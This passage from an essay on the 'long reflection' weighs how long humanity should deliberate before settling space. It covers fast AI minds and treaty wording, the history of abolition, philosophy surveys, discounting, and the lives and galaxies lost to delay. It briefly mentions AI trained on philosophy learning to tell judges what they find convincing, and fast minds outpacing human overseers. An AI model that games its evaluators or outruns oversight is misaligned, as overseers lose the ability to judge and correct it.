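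AI systems should be able to speed up moral philosophy because it needs little laboratory work. But without feedback, they could also make many mistakes quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI systems will earn trust through good forecasts and other answers that people can check, and that this trust might extend to questions that are harder to check. An excellent record in other subjects would be some evidence of good moral judgment, but not conclusive evidence, since Aristotle had such a record and was still wrong about slavery.

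Dai is more pessimistic. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he lists flaws that he thinks will be hard to fix even with AI assistance, including people's failure to understand what philosophy is. If he is right about that, developers have no reliable way to tell good philosophical answers from bad ones when they train an AI system, and the system may learn to produce whatever its judges find convincing. Ord is sympathetic, though he is not sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful claim. *For A Deep Reflection* replies in effect that humans are unlikely to be the best possible decision-makers, so something better should be possible. That is probably true, but people would still need a way to recognize the better decision-maker.

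In 2026, for example, one participant in the discussion of Dai's essay recorded his thoughts and asked Fable to improve them. The comment he posted was fluent and well organized, but it dismissed Dai's worries about moral theory on the grounds that morality is a set of rules that helped tribes survive. Many philosophers would dispute that claim, and no test could settle it.

### Which costs run on which clock

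Faster minds reduce only the losses and risks that depend on calendar time. Galaxies move out of reach as space expands, and asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity, at rates that don't depend on how fast anyone thinks. Suppose natural disasters have a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity in any given year. Over 10,000 calendar years, the risk adds up to about 1%. Minds 1,000 times faster could do the same amount of thinking in 10 calendar years, with a risk of 0.001%. The loss of galaxies would also be about a thousand times smaller.

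Boredom and some value drift (changes in what people value that do not come from better reasons) depend on deliberative time. If thinkers have a 1 in 10,000 chance each deliberative year of falling for a doctrine they can never reason their way out of, the chance that they will have done so after 10,000 deliberative years is about 63%, whether ten or ten thousand calendar years have passed. Other value drift comes from one human generation replacing another, and a reflection lasting ten calendar years would mostly avoid it.

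Some dangers grow with the amount of thinking. If research effort multiplies, people and machines will discover dangerous technologies sooner, along with useful ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that an explosion of new technology would raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. A decade containing a century's worth of inventions might be as dangerous as a century, or more so, because governments would have a tenth of the time to respond. Restricting the machines to philosophy would help if someone could enforce the restriction.

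Ord's hope that people will notice traps in time is also less plausible for faster minds than in his version, where humans think at roughly their usual pace. If minds run 1,000 times faster, human overseers would have about 18 calendar days to notice a trap that takes fifty deliberative years to close, though the fast minds might notice it themselves.

### What a rule stated in years would have to specify

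A treaty might forbid anyone to settle other star systems until after "a thousand years of reflection". A government whose AI systems ran 1,000 times faster than a human brain could claim to have complied after one year. Another government could run a thousand copies at human speed for a year and claim the same by counting person-years, although by that count 10 billion people would complete the thousand years in about three seconds.

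The people drafting the treaty would therefore have to specify whether it measures calendar time or deliberative time. Everyone can check calendar time without trusting anyone else, but a thousand calendar years could pass with hardly anybody thinking about the question. To verify deliberative time, inspectors would need access to the computers to establish how fast the minds ran, how long each had been running, and whether it had spent that time on ethics or on weapons design. The drafters would also have to decide whether to add together the years of successive generations of thinkers, and how far to discount copies of the same system. If the period started before anyone had built the machines, the years of construction would count toward calendar time but not toward deliberative time.

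A rule that combined deliberative and calendar time would be harder to cheat. It could require at least 10,000 deliberative years by several independently trained groups of thinkers, and at least 50 calendar years, enough for two generations to grow up under any new institutions and for ordinary people to examine the results. Thinkers running 1,000 times faster than humans would meet the first requirement in a decade. They could keep working for the remaining 40 years, which faster computers could not shorten.

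## How fast moral understanding improves

The rate of moral learning is how much another year of reflection would improve the chance of a good final choice. It could therefore be higher among people who are badly wrong but learning fast than among sages with nothing left to learn. It could be zero even in a society whose moral views changed every decade, if the new views were no better than the old ones.

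As a reflection goes on, the chance of a good choice could change in at least four ways. It might rise quickly and then level off, because people correct the worst mistakes within a few decades and then argue over details. It might rise slowly for thousands of years. It might show no net gain, however long people argue. Or it might rise for a while and then fall, as a doctrine hardens or a faction learns how to manipulate everyone else. The figures below are invented and assume that a choice made today would have a 20% chance of being good.

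| Curve | After 50 years | After 500 years | After 5,000 years | Length it favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick gains that level off | 55% | 60% | 60% | Decades, perhaps a century |
| Slow gains with a long tail | 21% | 30% | 65% | Thousands of years |
| No net gain | 20% | 20% | 20% | None, unless people are waiting for safety |
| Gain followed by decline | 40% | 50% | 15% | A few centuries at most |

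After fifty years of reflection, slow improvement in moral understanding would look almost the same as none. Participants who gave up then would be right if understanding was not improving, but if it was improving slowly, they would throw away most of humanity's chance of making a good choice. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so any estimate has to rest on indirect evidence, mainly the history of moral change and the state of philosophy.

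### The historical record

Ord bases his preference for thousands of years on the moral progress of the past three thousand, and that preference fits the curve of slow gains. Dai relies on the same record, though he finds it mysterious. But in *The Long (Self-)Correction* he also hopes that the progress will "continue to snowball", which would mean that it speeds up as people get better at correcting themselves.

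One difficulty is that people judge the past by their current values, so almost any series of changes would look like progress toward the present. A participant in the discussion of Dai's essay half-seriously suggests limiting future change to what people in 2026 could accept, because if nearly everyone later held values that people now hate, some all-consuming ideology would probably have taken over. But the participant admits that earlier civilizations following this rule would have locked in the worship of God and the obedience of wives to their husbands.

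A fairer test is whether people who held the old view had reasons of their own to give it up. The abolition of slavery passes this test reasonably well. Many slaveholders were Christians who believed that everyone had a soul, and some American slaveholders had signed a declaration that all men are created equal.

### How long abolition took

The answer depends on when one starts counting. Aristotle's defense of slavery was partly a reply to people who thought it was contrary to nature, so the objection existed by about 330 BC, but it started no lasting movement. Sustained argument is easier to date from 1688, when four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers. Organized national campaigning began in Britain in 1787, when a committee against the slave trade formed in London.

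| Counting from | To British abolition (1833) | To American abolition (1865) | To Brazilian abolition (1888) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponents Aristotle answered, about 330 BC | About 2,160 years | About 2,190 years | About 2,220 years |
| The Germantown protest, 1688 | 145 years | 177 years | 200 years |
| The London committee, 1787 | 46 years | 78 years | 101 years |

The Germantown protest already appealed to a rule that all its readers knew, that people should treat others as they would want others to treat them. Yet the Quakers of Philadelphia, a small religious community that took conscience seriously, did not forbid their members to own slaves until 1776. Discovering the argument took very little of the 150 to 200 years between the early protests and the laws. Most of that time went on getting people to accept it and defeating those who profited from ignoring it.

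Argument, politics and economics all helped end slavery, and nobody can say exactly how much each mattered. Argument seems to best explain why so many British people with nothing to gain signed petitions and gave up slave-grown sugar. Politics largely decided when slavery ended. Enslaved people in what is now Haiti freed themselves by a revolt that began in 1791, Britain paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, and the United States fought a civil war. Some historians think Britain could afford to abolish slavery because its sugar colonies were in decline, while others reply that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it in 1807.

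A participant in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* thinks that technology and incentives explain all of the moral improvement. A rich person in 2026 can pay servants for small chores, whereas a noble in 1526 would have found slaves much more useful. Machines also give people more time to think about ethics, and cameras make it riskier for public figures to behave badly. The participant cites the treatment of animals as evidence that people's underlying morals have changed little. Most people say they oppose cruelty to animals but still pay for it, because condemning it is respectable and eating meat is normal. On this account, more years of reflection would bring no more moral progress unless new technology changed the incentives again.

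This explains some of the change but fits the American case badly. The cotton gin, a machine patented in 1794 that separates cotton fibers from seeds, made slavery far more profitable. The number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. A machine that replaces labor can lower the cost of treating people decently, but one that makes labor more valuable can raise it, and somebody still has to want slavery to end. The example of animals can also be read more hopefully, since a society that condemns cruelty while paying for it may be at the stage Pennsylvania's Quakers had reached in 1688.

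If the participant is even partly right, though, the past is a poor guide to a decision about the galaxies. People gave up slavery partly because living without it became easier. The decent way to settle the universe may not be the easiest, and if it isn't, people whose circumstances improved more than their values might choose badly.

Stocker draws a different warning from Aristotle's example. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, the philosophers of a long reflection might just as blindly defend whatever their own society depends on.

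### What slows people down

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai lists eight human flaws that help explain why progress might be slow. Some would slow learning directly. He thinks people have no workable moral framework, because consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), deontology (which starts from duties) and virtue ethics (which starts from character) all have serious problems. He also thinks people are bad at long-range strategy and philosophy.

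Other flaws on the list would stop people from noticing how little they had learned. Because people overrate their competence and don't see their own flaws, they settle for partial solutions, such as building an AI that follows somebody's favorite moral theory.

The remaining flaws could turn a gain into a decline. In practice, morality is partly a competition for status, and careful philosophy earns little of it. Much of what people do comes from a desire for power and rank, which one person can gain only at another's expense, but people seldom discuss this. They are also easy to manipulate through flattery, hero worship or plausible arguments. Dai's examples of such arguments are Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy of self-interest, and dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet Union.

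Some participants in the discussion don't accept the list. One suspects that societies have good reason to give philosophers low status, because a culture that honored reflection most would get little done. This participant also thinks the real obstacle is that people are bad at coordinating on a large scale, which Dai mentions only in passing. Dai's evidence of overconfidence includes the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder wanted to do as much good as possible. But another participant argues that the disaster would not have happened if the founder had followed ordinary moral rules, so people already have a framework that works. That seems right about running an exchange, but rules against fraud offer little help in deciding how many people should exist.

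If people can fix the flaws on Dai's list, learning might be slow for centuries while they work on them and much faster afterwards. A poor record in the early years would then be a weak reason to give up. Dai accepts that the whole process may fail if people can't fix these flaws.

### What philosophers have managed to agree on

Academic philosophy provides a more direct measure, because philosophers have worked on some of the same questions for centuries. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers says he thinks philosophy obviously makes progress, and asks why it makes so much less than the hard sciences. He measures progress by how far a whole community moves toward agreement on true answers to its big questions. For a fair comparison, he counts questions that were big at the start of a period, because a question seems big now partly because people still disagree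 about it.

Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set out in 1900, and partly solved seven more. By contrast, Chalmers finds that philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), and have come close on almost none.

He also draws on a survey he ran in 2009 with the philosopher David Bourget for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. They put 30 questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in the English-speaking analytic tradition, and about 47% replied. Respondents could accept an answer, lean toward it, or give another response, such as that the question was unclear. Only one view, that there is a world outside the mind and that we can know about it, got more than 80% support. On 23 of the 30 questions, no view reached 60%. The results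 for the moral and political questions were as follows.

| Question | Answers | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Are there moral truths? | Moral realism (yes) 56%, anti-realism (no) 28% | 16% |
| Do moral judgments express beliefs that can be true or false? | Yes 66%, no 17% | 17% |
| Does judging an act right necessarily motivate a person to do it? | Yes 35%, no 30% | 35% |
| Which general theory of ethics is right? | Deontology 26%, consequentialism 24%, virtue ethics 18% | 32% |
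| Which political philosophy is right? | Egalitarianism 35%, communitarianism 14%, libertarianism 10% | 41% |
| Should a bystander turn a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one? | Yes 68%, no 8% | 24% |

Philosophers agreed far more about what to do in the trolley problem than about which theory explains the answer. This suggests that people may be able to agree on an action long before they agree on the reasons for it, which is encouraging if the reflection aims at a good decision but less so if it aims at a final theory of value. However, the trolley problem is an easy case for intuition because it involves only six people on two tracks, and nobody has comparable intuitions about how to use a galaxy.

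A single survey measures agreement at one moment, but the rate of learning depends on how agreement changes. Chalmers also guesses that, if philosophers have been converging on the truth at all, the share with true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 may have been 10 to 20% higher in 2009 than in 1809. If that means 10 to 20 percentage points in 200 years, raising the share from 50% to 90% at the same pace would take another 400 to 800 years. This is close to the "centuries (or more)" in Ord's book, but the similarity is weak evidence because the guess covers questions about God and the mind as well as ethics, and a theist would count the profession's shift toward atheism as a move away from the truth.

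#### What a second survey can add

Bourget and Chalmers repeated their 2009 survey in 2020. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* covered 100 questions and drew on 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world. The philosophy news site Daily Nous cautions in *What Philosophers Believe* that readers can't compare the main results directly with those of 2009, because the surveyed population had changed. PhilPapers therefore offers three narrower comparisons: between similar sets of leading departments, the same departments, and the same people. Comparing departments captures new philosophers replacing old ones, while comparing the same people shows whether individuals changed their minds.

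Eleven years is too short to reveal the kind of progress Chalmers has in mind. If opinion moves 10 to 20 percentage points in 200 years, it would move between half a point and one point between the surveys. The 2009 survey had about 940 replies, which gives a margin of error of roughly three points if they were a random sample. Two surveys of that size could easily miss the change or show one in the wrong direction. Even a clear shift would be hard to interpret, since philosophers follow fashions. Bourget and Chalmers would have to repeat their survey for a century or more before they could tell slow gains from none, and participants in a long reflection might need about as long.

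#### Why agreement comes slowly

Chalmers thinks progress is slow partly because philosophers can usually reject a premise without giving up much. A biologist who denies a well-replicated observation loses the argument, but a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can work backwards to a premise they can deny, then defend a more refined version of the old view. Arguments therefore eliminate bad versions of each theory but not the main theories themselves. As a result, consequentialists and deontologists have learned a great deal from each other without coming to agree.

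He suggests several deeper causes, each of which would affect the right length for a reflection differently. If philosophers are talking past each other, careful definitions might settle some disputes quickly. If human minds are badly suited to philosophy, extra centuries might not help. The philosophers Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen think people aren't intelligent enough to answer the big questions. If they're right, unenhanced humans would make no further progress on those questions however long they waited.

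Van Inwagen argues that humans are unlikely to be only just clever enough for philosophy, so they probably fall short. Chalmers doubts this argument because people already seem to be only just clever enough for mathematics and science, yet have answered a huge range of questions there. He suggests that major progress may become possible beyond a certain level of philosophical sophistication, which people are still working their way up to. He leaves open both this possibility and the possibility that humans aren't clever enough.

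The survey also leaves out some of the questions on which people have learned most, such as whether slavery was wrong. Chalmers mentions that philosophers may no longer consider whether all people are equal a big question because society at large now agrees on it. Philosophers' disagreements about ethical theory are therefore weak evidence of how fast whole societies can give up terrible practices, and a long reflection would need progress in both ethical theory and social practice.

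### Whether holding back growth would slow learning

Critics of the long reflection argue that it might damage people's ability to learn. Groups and firms that badly misunderstand the world tend to fail. A merchant who misjudges customers can go bankrupt, and a bridge can collapse if its engineer miscalculates. People who do such work also develop habits of careful reasoning that they can apply to ethics.

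If humanity stopped growing and competing, beliefs would face fewer tests of this kind. They would spread because they were fun, showed loyalty to a group or made dissenters afraid to speak. In a static economy, one person could get richer only if someone else got poorer, so people would also have a strong motive to invent moral arguments for why they deserved a larger share. On this view, moral understanding might rise while old habits of thought lasted, and then decline. Humanity would do better to keep growing, and perhaps settle other star systems, while it reflected.

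In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord replied to Hanson that only radical technologies and choices would wait. Firms could still fail, and engineers would still find out whether their bridges stood up, so his reply also answers most of the worry about a reflection lasting decades or a few centuries.

This argument is less convincing for a reflection lasting thousands of years. An economy growing by 2% a year would be about 400 million times its present size after a thousand years, which is hard to imagine on one planet. Settling the galaxy would only postpone the problem, because after ten thousand years the economy would have grown by a factor of about 10^86, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A very long future will include a lot of slow growth whether or not people reflect first, so people will need other ways to keep their thinking honest.

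The critics also overestimate how much people learn about morality from competition. Slaveholding societies competed successfully for thousands of years, and slave traders watched their profits carefully. Competition in markets and wars exposes mistakes about prices and weapons, but it gives cruel people no reason to stop if cruelty helps them compete. This doesn't refute the claim about habits of thought, because someone who regularly discovers mistakes at work may be quicker to suspect them in ethics.

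Migration could provide a more relevant test. *What We Owe The Future* suggests letting people move fairly freely, since their choices give some evidence about which societies are better. But this evidence can mislead. A pleasant society that raised no children could sustain itself with migrants from a slightly less pleasant one that did, and it would look better even though it could not survive alone. Still, a society that people keep leaving has probably got something wrong, even if its philosophers argue convincingly that it hasn't.

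### Whether there is anything to converge on

Stocker doubts that moral progress, however slow, has an endpoint. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that some values may each be worth choosing yet be impossible to combine. His main example is the conflict between Classical and Christian ideals, which remain unreconciled after two thousand years of shared history. In his view, nobody could build a state on the Classical model without systematically breaking Christian moral rules. Even within the Classical world, ideals conflicted. Athens had broad political participation, while Sparta had compulsory military service under kings and an aristocracy.

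Stocker thinks people might well agree on something as basic as the Golden Rule, but we already teach that to five-year-olds. The long reflection would have to find the single best way to organize society, and there may not be one.

He is right that more time would not reveal a best society if none exists. But people could learn that none exists, which would be very useful to know before one group imposed its ideal on everyone. Two thousand years of failure also don't prove that the conflict will last forever, since slavery lasted longer than that before it was abolished. Some rival ways of life could also coexist in different places. That would work for communities that differ over art or religion, but it would be a poor solution for Sparta, whose citizens lived off the labor of a subject population.

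Another objection is that the result may depend on the path people take. If there is no moral truth beyond what people would value after ideal reflection, with full information and plenty of time, then someone has to say what counts as ideal. A participant in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* asks in what order a person should read world history, Western philosophy and Eastern philosophy, since what they read first affects how they understand the rest. Slightly different versions of the same process might end in fierce disagreement, even with perfect memory and enormous intelligence.

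People have no neutral way to choose between the versions. If they use the procedure they favor today, their present mistakes will shape the choice. If they look for the procedure they would favor after ideal reflection, they must already know which reflection is ideal. More facts may not help, because two people can know everything about a society and still disagree about whether it is worth creating. At some point people would have to decide what to value, and no further discovery could show whether they had decided correctly.

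How serious this is depends on how much the results would differ. Humanity could get some evidence of this by letting several communities reflect separately for a century and then comparing their conclusions. If the conclusions had converged, that would be better evidence of real learning than agreement within one community, where people may have copied their neighbors. If they had diverged, another century of reflection in any one community would be unlikely to produce an answer that the others had reason to accept.

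### Reflection without moral truth

Reflection could be worthwhile even if there is no moral truth to find. People can be wrong about facts that matter to them, such as whether fish feel pain or whether a digital mind is conscious. Their values may conflict in ways they haven't noticed, or they may want something they would hate once they had it. One participant in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* distinguishes between what people want beforehand, what they enjoy at the time and what they approve of afterwards. Someone may want to check a lock ten times without enjoying it, or approve of exercise without liking it. The participant wonders whether more reflection could settle which of the three counts most. Dai answers that it plausibly could, but that people would first need to do much more philosophy.

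People might also agree on which futures to rule out. Hardly anyone would, on reflection, favor a galaxy full of torture, even if everyone's ideal future were different. Chalmers notes that philosophers are especially good at agreeing that particular views are wrong, which suggests that a reflection could make early progress by ruling out terrible futures.

The useful length would probably be shorter, however. Once people had learned the relevant facts, noticed the conflicts in their values and ruled out the futures they would regret, further thought might still change their views but would not improve them, so a view reached after five thousand years would be no better than one reached after five hundred. This fits the curve of quick gains that level off, although the facts could take a long time to establish. If scientists needed six centuries to learn which minds are conscious, people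 who cared about suffering would have good reason to wait.

Humanity can't safely choose the shorter period just by assuming that there is no moral truth. Whether moral truth exists is itself one of philosophy's big questions, and people may not have settled it by the time they have to decide how long to reflect.

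## What is lost by waiting

A long reflection would lose something of value even if nothing went wrong during it. While people deliberate, stars burn without anyone using their energy, galaxies move out of reach, and patients die of diseases that the postponed technologies might have cured. How much these losses matter depends more on whose lives one counts than on the astronomy.

### Bostrom's count of lives

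Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity forgoes for every second that it delays settling space. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes the Milky Way:

1. The supercluster contains roughly 10^13 stars.
2. Each star could power a planet-sized computer like the one in his simulation argument, which would be fast enough to simulate 10^25 people at a time.
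3. All the stars together could support 10^38 people. If each person lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 per second.

He gives a lower figure for readers who doubt that people could live in a computer. If each star supported 10 billion biological people, each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason for the greatest possible haste. None of those people will exist if humanity dies out first, and galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses very little of the total. He says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If a settled universe would produce value at a steady rate for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that value,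 which equals the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing everything.

The wiki entry *astronomical waste* notes that writers often use Bostrom's phrase for the value lost if expansion fails, although his paper used it for the value lost through delay. People who invoke astronomical waste may therefore be arguing for caution.

### Why galaxies move out of reach

Humanity could wait tens of billions of years and still reach the Virgo Supercluster, so Bostrom's estimate counts unused energy but no lost galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how many galaxies humanity would lose by delaying. He uses the term "affectable universe" for everything that people could still influence from Earth.

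The part of the universe we can reach shrinks because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Gravity holds the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies of its Local Group together, but all other groups are moving away. Light sent toward a distant galaxy has to cross the original gap and the space that opens up on the way. If the galaxy is too far away, space opens up faster than the light can cross it. Light that leaves today can reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Light that leaves next year will fall short of that limit by about one light year.

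The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion each year. Because the region is a sphere, its volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion, by about one part in 5 billion a year. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, and Ord calculates that about three of them move out of reach each year.

| Length of wait | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Number lost |
|---|---|---|
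| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 30,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 3 million |
| 100 million years | 2% | 300 million |

The loss becomes serious only after much longer delays. If humanity waited a billion years, it would lose access to about a fifth of the galaxies, and after roughly 150 billion years it could no longer leave the Local Group.

In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord says that humanity has at most millions of years before it starts losing appreciable fractions of the future. In 2021 he thought that even tens of millions of years might not matter much proportionally. A delay of 10 million years would lose 0.2% of the reachable galaxies, and it is debatable whether that is appreciable. MacAskill's million years would lose only one galaxy in 5,000.

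Slower spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies but lose about the same share of them by waiting. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth as many, and a thousand-year wait would put about three galaxies out of reach. Spacecraft that were 1% faster could reach about 3% more galaxies, which would make up for a delay of almost 150 million years. If engineers kept improving their designs during the reflection, humanity might be able to reach more galaxies than if it had left at once.

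The unused energy may matter even less. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole could turn 5.7% of its mass into light. For a civilization that learned to do this, the wasted starlight would be a small loss. Ord adds that computing could take far less energy in the distant future, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls as the universe cools. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned how useful waiting to compute would be. If Ord is right about energy, though, a delay would postpone most of the lives in Bostrom's count without preventing them.

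All of these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. When Ord wrote, measurements fitted that assumption to within about 10%, but other models remained possible. In some, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, so humanity would have less time to spare. In others, there would be no limit to how many galaxies people could eventually reach.

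### Why a total utilitarian looks at the share

Losing three galaxies a year is a great loss, even if they are a tiny share of the total. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, cites Bostrom's 2014 estimate that the future could contain at least 10^35 human lives, or 10^58 if digital people are possible. Even on the smaller figure, losing 0.0002% of the future to a 10,000-year wait would mean 2 × 10^29 fewer lives.

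A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being across all time, would take this loss seriously. But a better final choice would improve the rest of the 10^35 lives, so the number of lives cancels out of the comparison. A 10,000-year reflection breaks even if it raises the expected value of the future by one part in 500,000. If the chance of a good choice is 50% now, the reflection has to raise it only to 50.0001%.

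Almost any real progress in moral understanding would clear that bar. But the bar doesn't account for the chance of a catastrophe during the wait, which could easily be a much larger loss. And if people learn nothing, they will have given up 2 × 10^29 lives for no benefit.

### What people alive now would lose

The calculation changes on person-affecting views, which give special weight to people who already exist. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom points out that extinction would then be bad mainly because it would cut perhaps 40 years from each existing life. That would be a huge disaster, but it would no longer outweigh every other concern. Speed also matters more, because people now alive can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die.

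In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what this implies for when humanity should launch superintelligence. The paper is not about a long reflection, but superintelligence is the main thing Ord would put on hold, so the model gives some idea of what the present population would lose under his version.

The model gives the average person 40 more years, which corresponds to a 1 in 40 risk of death each year. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and the yearly risk falls to 1 in 1,400. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when:

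(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. But life expectancy is only an average, and as Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

He then lets the danger fall as safety research continues. Suppose a launch today has a probability p of killing everyone, and research removes a share g of the remaining risk each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), the wait that gives existing people the most years of life is:

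best wait = (1/r) × ln[p × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

Here m0 is the present death rate of 1/40, and m1 is the later rate of 1/1,400. If the formula gives zero or less, waiting doesn't help.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
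| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

People soon have little reason to go on waiting if research reduces the risk quickly, but many of them will die before the launch becomes much safer if progress is slow. Bostrom also tries versions of the model with risk-averse people, safety tests and a burst of progress once the system exists, and most of these still favor waits of months or a few years. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He also says he set aside the perspective that counts future generations, so the model can't determine the best date all things considered.

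The same death rate gives a rough estimate of how many people would miss the cures. About 22% of those alive at the start would die during a wait of ten years, 71% during one of fifty years and 92% during one of a hundred years. For someone who cares only about the present population, most of the loss therefore comes in the first few decades. A reflection of 10,000 years would be no worse for these people than one of 1,000 years, because they would all be dead before either ended.

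People with the most to gain from speed don't necessarily want it. The mathematician Haggstrom, writing in *full speed ahead* at 58, probably has fewer years left than the average person in the model. Yet he says that Bostrom argues for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances, and he worries that AI could kill him before he turns 65. Someone may oppose speed because they reject the model's assumptions about risk, or because they care about more than their own lifespan.

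Existing people would lose far less under MacAskill's version of the long reflection, in which superintelligence comes first. They could have their cures while humanity debated what to do with the galaxies. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, about half of them would live through a thousand-year debate. It isn't clear how much they would lose by waiting to use the galaxies' resources. In 2003, Bostrom observed that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money, though Bostrom thought that advanced technology might provide better ways to turn resources into well-being.

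Ord's version allows ordinary medical research to continue, which could also reduce the risk of dying during the wait. Bostrom imagines that people become confident of a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting fifty years would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

### Discounting future welfare

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Some of their reasons are practical, such as the chance that it will never arrive. Pure time preference means giving people's welfare less weight simply because it lies in the future. At a rate of 1% a year, welfare 1,000 years away counts for about 1/20,000 as much as the same welfare today.

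A discount rate of 1% a year would rule out most of the proposed lengths. Each year of delay would reduce the value of everything after it by 1%, which is 50 million times the share of galaxies lost in that year. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of making a good choice today, and only a good choice has any value. Even a reflection that was certain to succeed could make the future only five times as valuable in expectation. Discounting at 1% a year would cancel that gain in about 160 years, so a longer reflection could not be worthwhile. At 0.1% a year, the limit would be about 1,600 years.

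Bostrom's trade-off between risk and delay also depends on not discounting the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of a year or two, rather than his 10 million years.

Utilitarians usually reject a pure time preference, and its implications are hard to accept. Somebody in 1026 who discounted at 1% a year would have thought it better to save one neighbor than 20,000 people in 2026. Bostrom suggests that utilitarians may have to compromise on rejecting time preference if their actions could affect infinitely many people, but he leaves that possibility aside. It is hard to see why that possibility would justify a rate as high as 1%.

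Discounting the future can favor a longer wait. In Bostrom's 2026 model, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3 if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Discounting removes most of the value of living for centuries, while an early death still counts almost in full. If life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now, discounting can instead shorten the best wait, because every year of waiting postpones that improvement.

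### Who bears the loss

People who are already badly off would often lose the most from waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose if it goes badly and may not live to see better odds. A healthy 30-year-old in a rich country can be more patient. He thinks the best date would be earlier if governments gave extra weight to the worst off.

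A long reflection would also harm people born after it began. At the present rate, 620 billion people would die over 10,000 years, about six times as many as have ever lived. Some would suffer from conditions that the postponed technologies could have cured, and hardly any would live to see the future that waiting had improved. Animals, which would have no say in the decision, would also go on suffering.

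If the reflection had ended earlier, different people would have been born, so those born late in the wait can't complain that a shorter one would have given them better lives. That seems a poor reason to disregard a child in pain five centuries from now. But someone who cared above all about preventing suffering might still want to wait, because the suffering would at least stay on one planet, whereas settlers with bad values could spread it across billions of galaxies.

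Much of today's suffering could end without any of the technologies on hold. A participant in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that humanity begin with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty and replacing factory-farmed meat with plant-based food that tastes as good. Waiting prolongs only the suffering that superintelligence could relieve and narrower tools could not. That may be very little of the suffering from malaria, which doctors already know how to prevent and treat, but a great deal of the suffering from aging.

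It would therefore make sense for humanity to assess medical technologies first and the settlement of other galaxies last. Delaying a safe treatment for aging by fifty years could deprive billions of people of most of the life they might have had, while delaying the launch of spacecraft by fifty years would lose about 150 galaxies out of 20 billion.

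## Risks that build up during the wait

A million-year wait would put one reachable galaxy in 5,000 out of reach, but a single catastrophe during that time could cost humanity all of them. If the chance of catastrophe is h in every century, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n centuries is:

1 − (1 − h)^n

If each year of waiting carries a small, constant chance h of catastrophe, the total chance over n years is close to h × n while that product is small, so doubling the wait roughly doubles the risk. When h × n reaches 1, the chance of catastrophe is about 63%.

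| Risk per century | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years | Over 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 17% | 84% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. He estimates the risk from all causes this century at 1 in 6. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he says people could survive only a handful of centuries at that level of risk.

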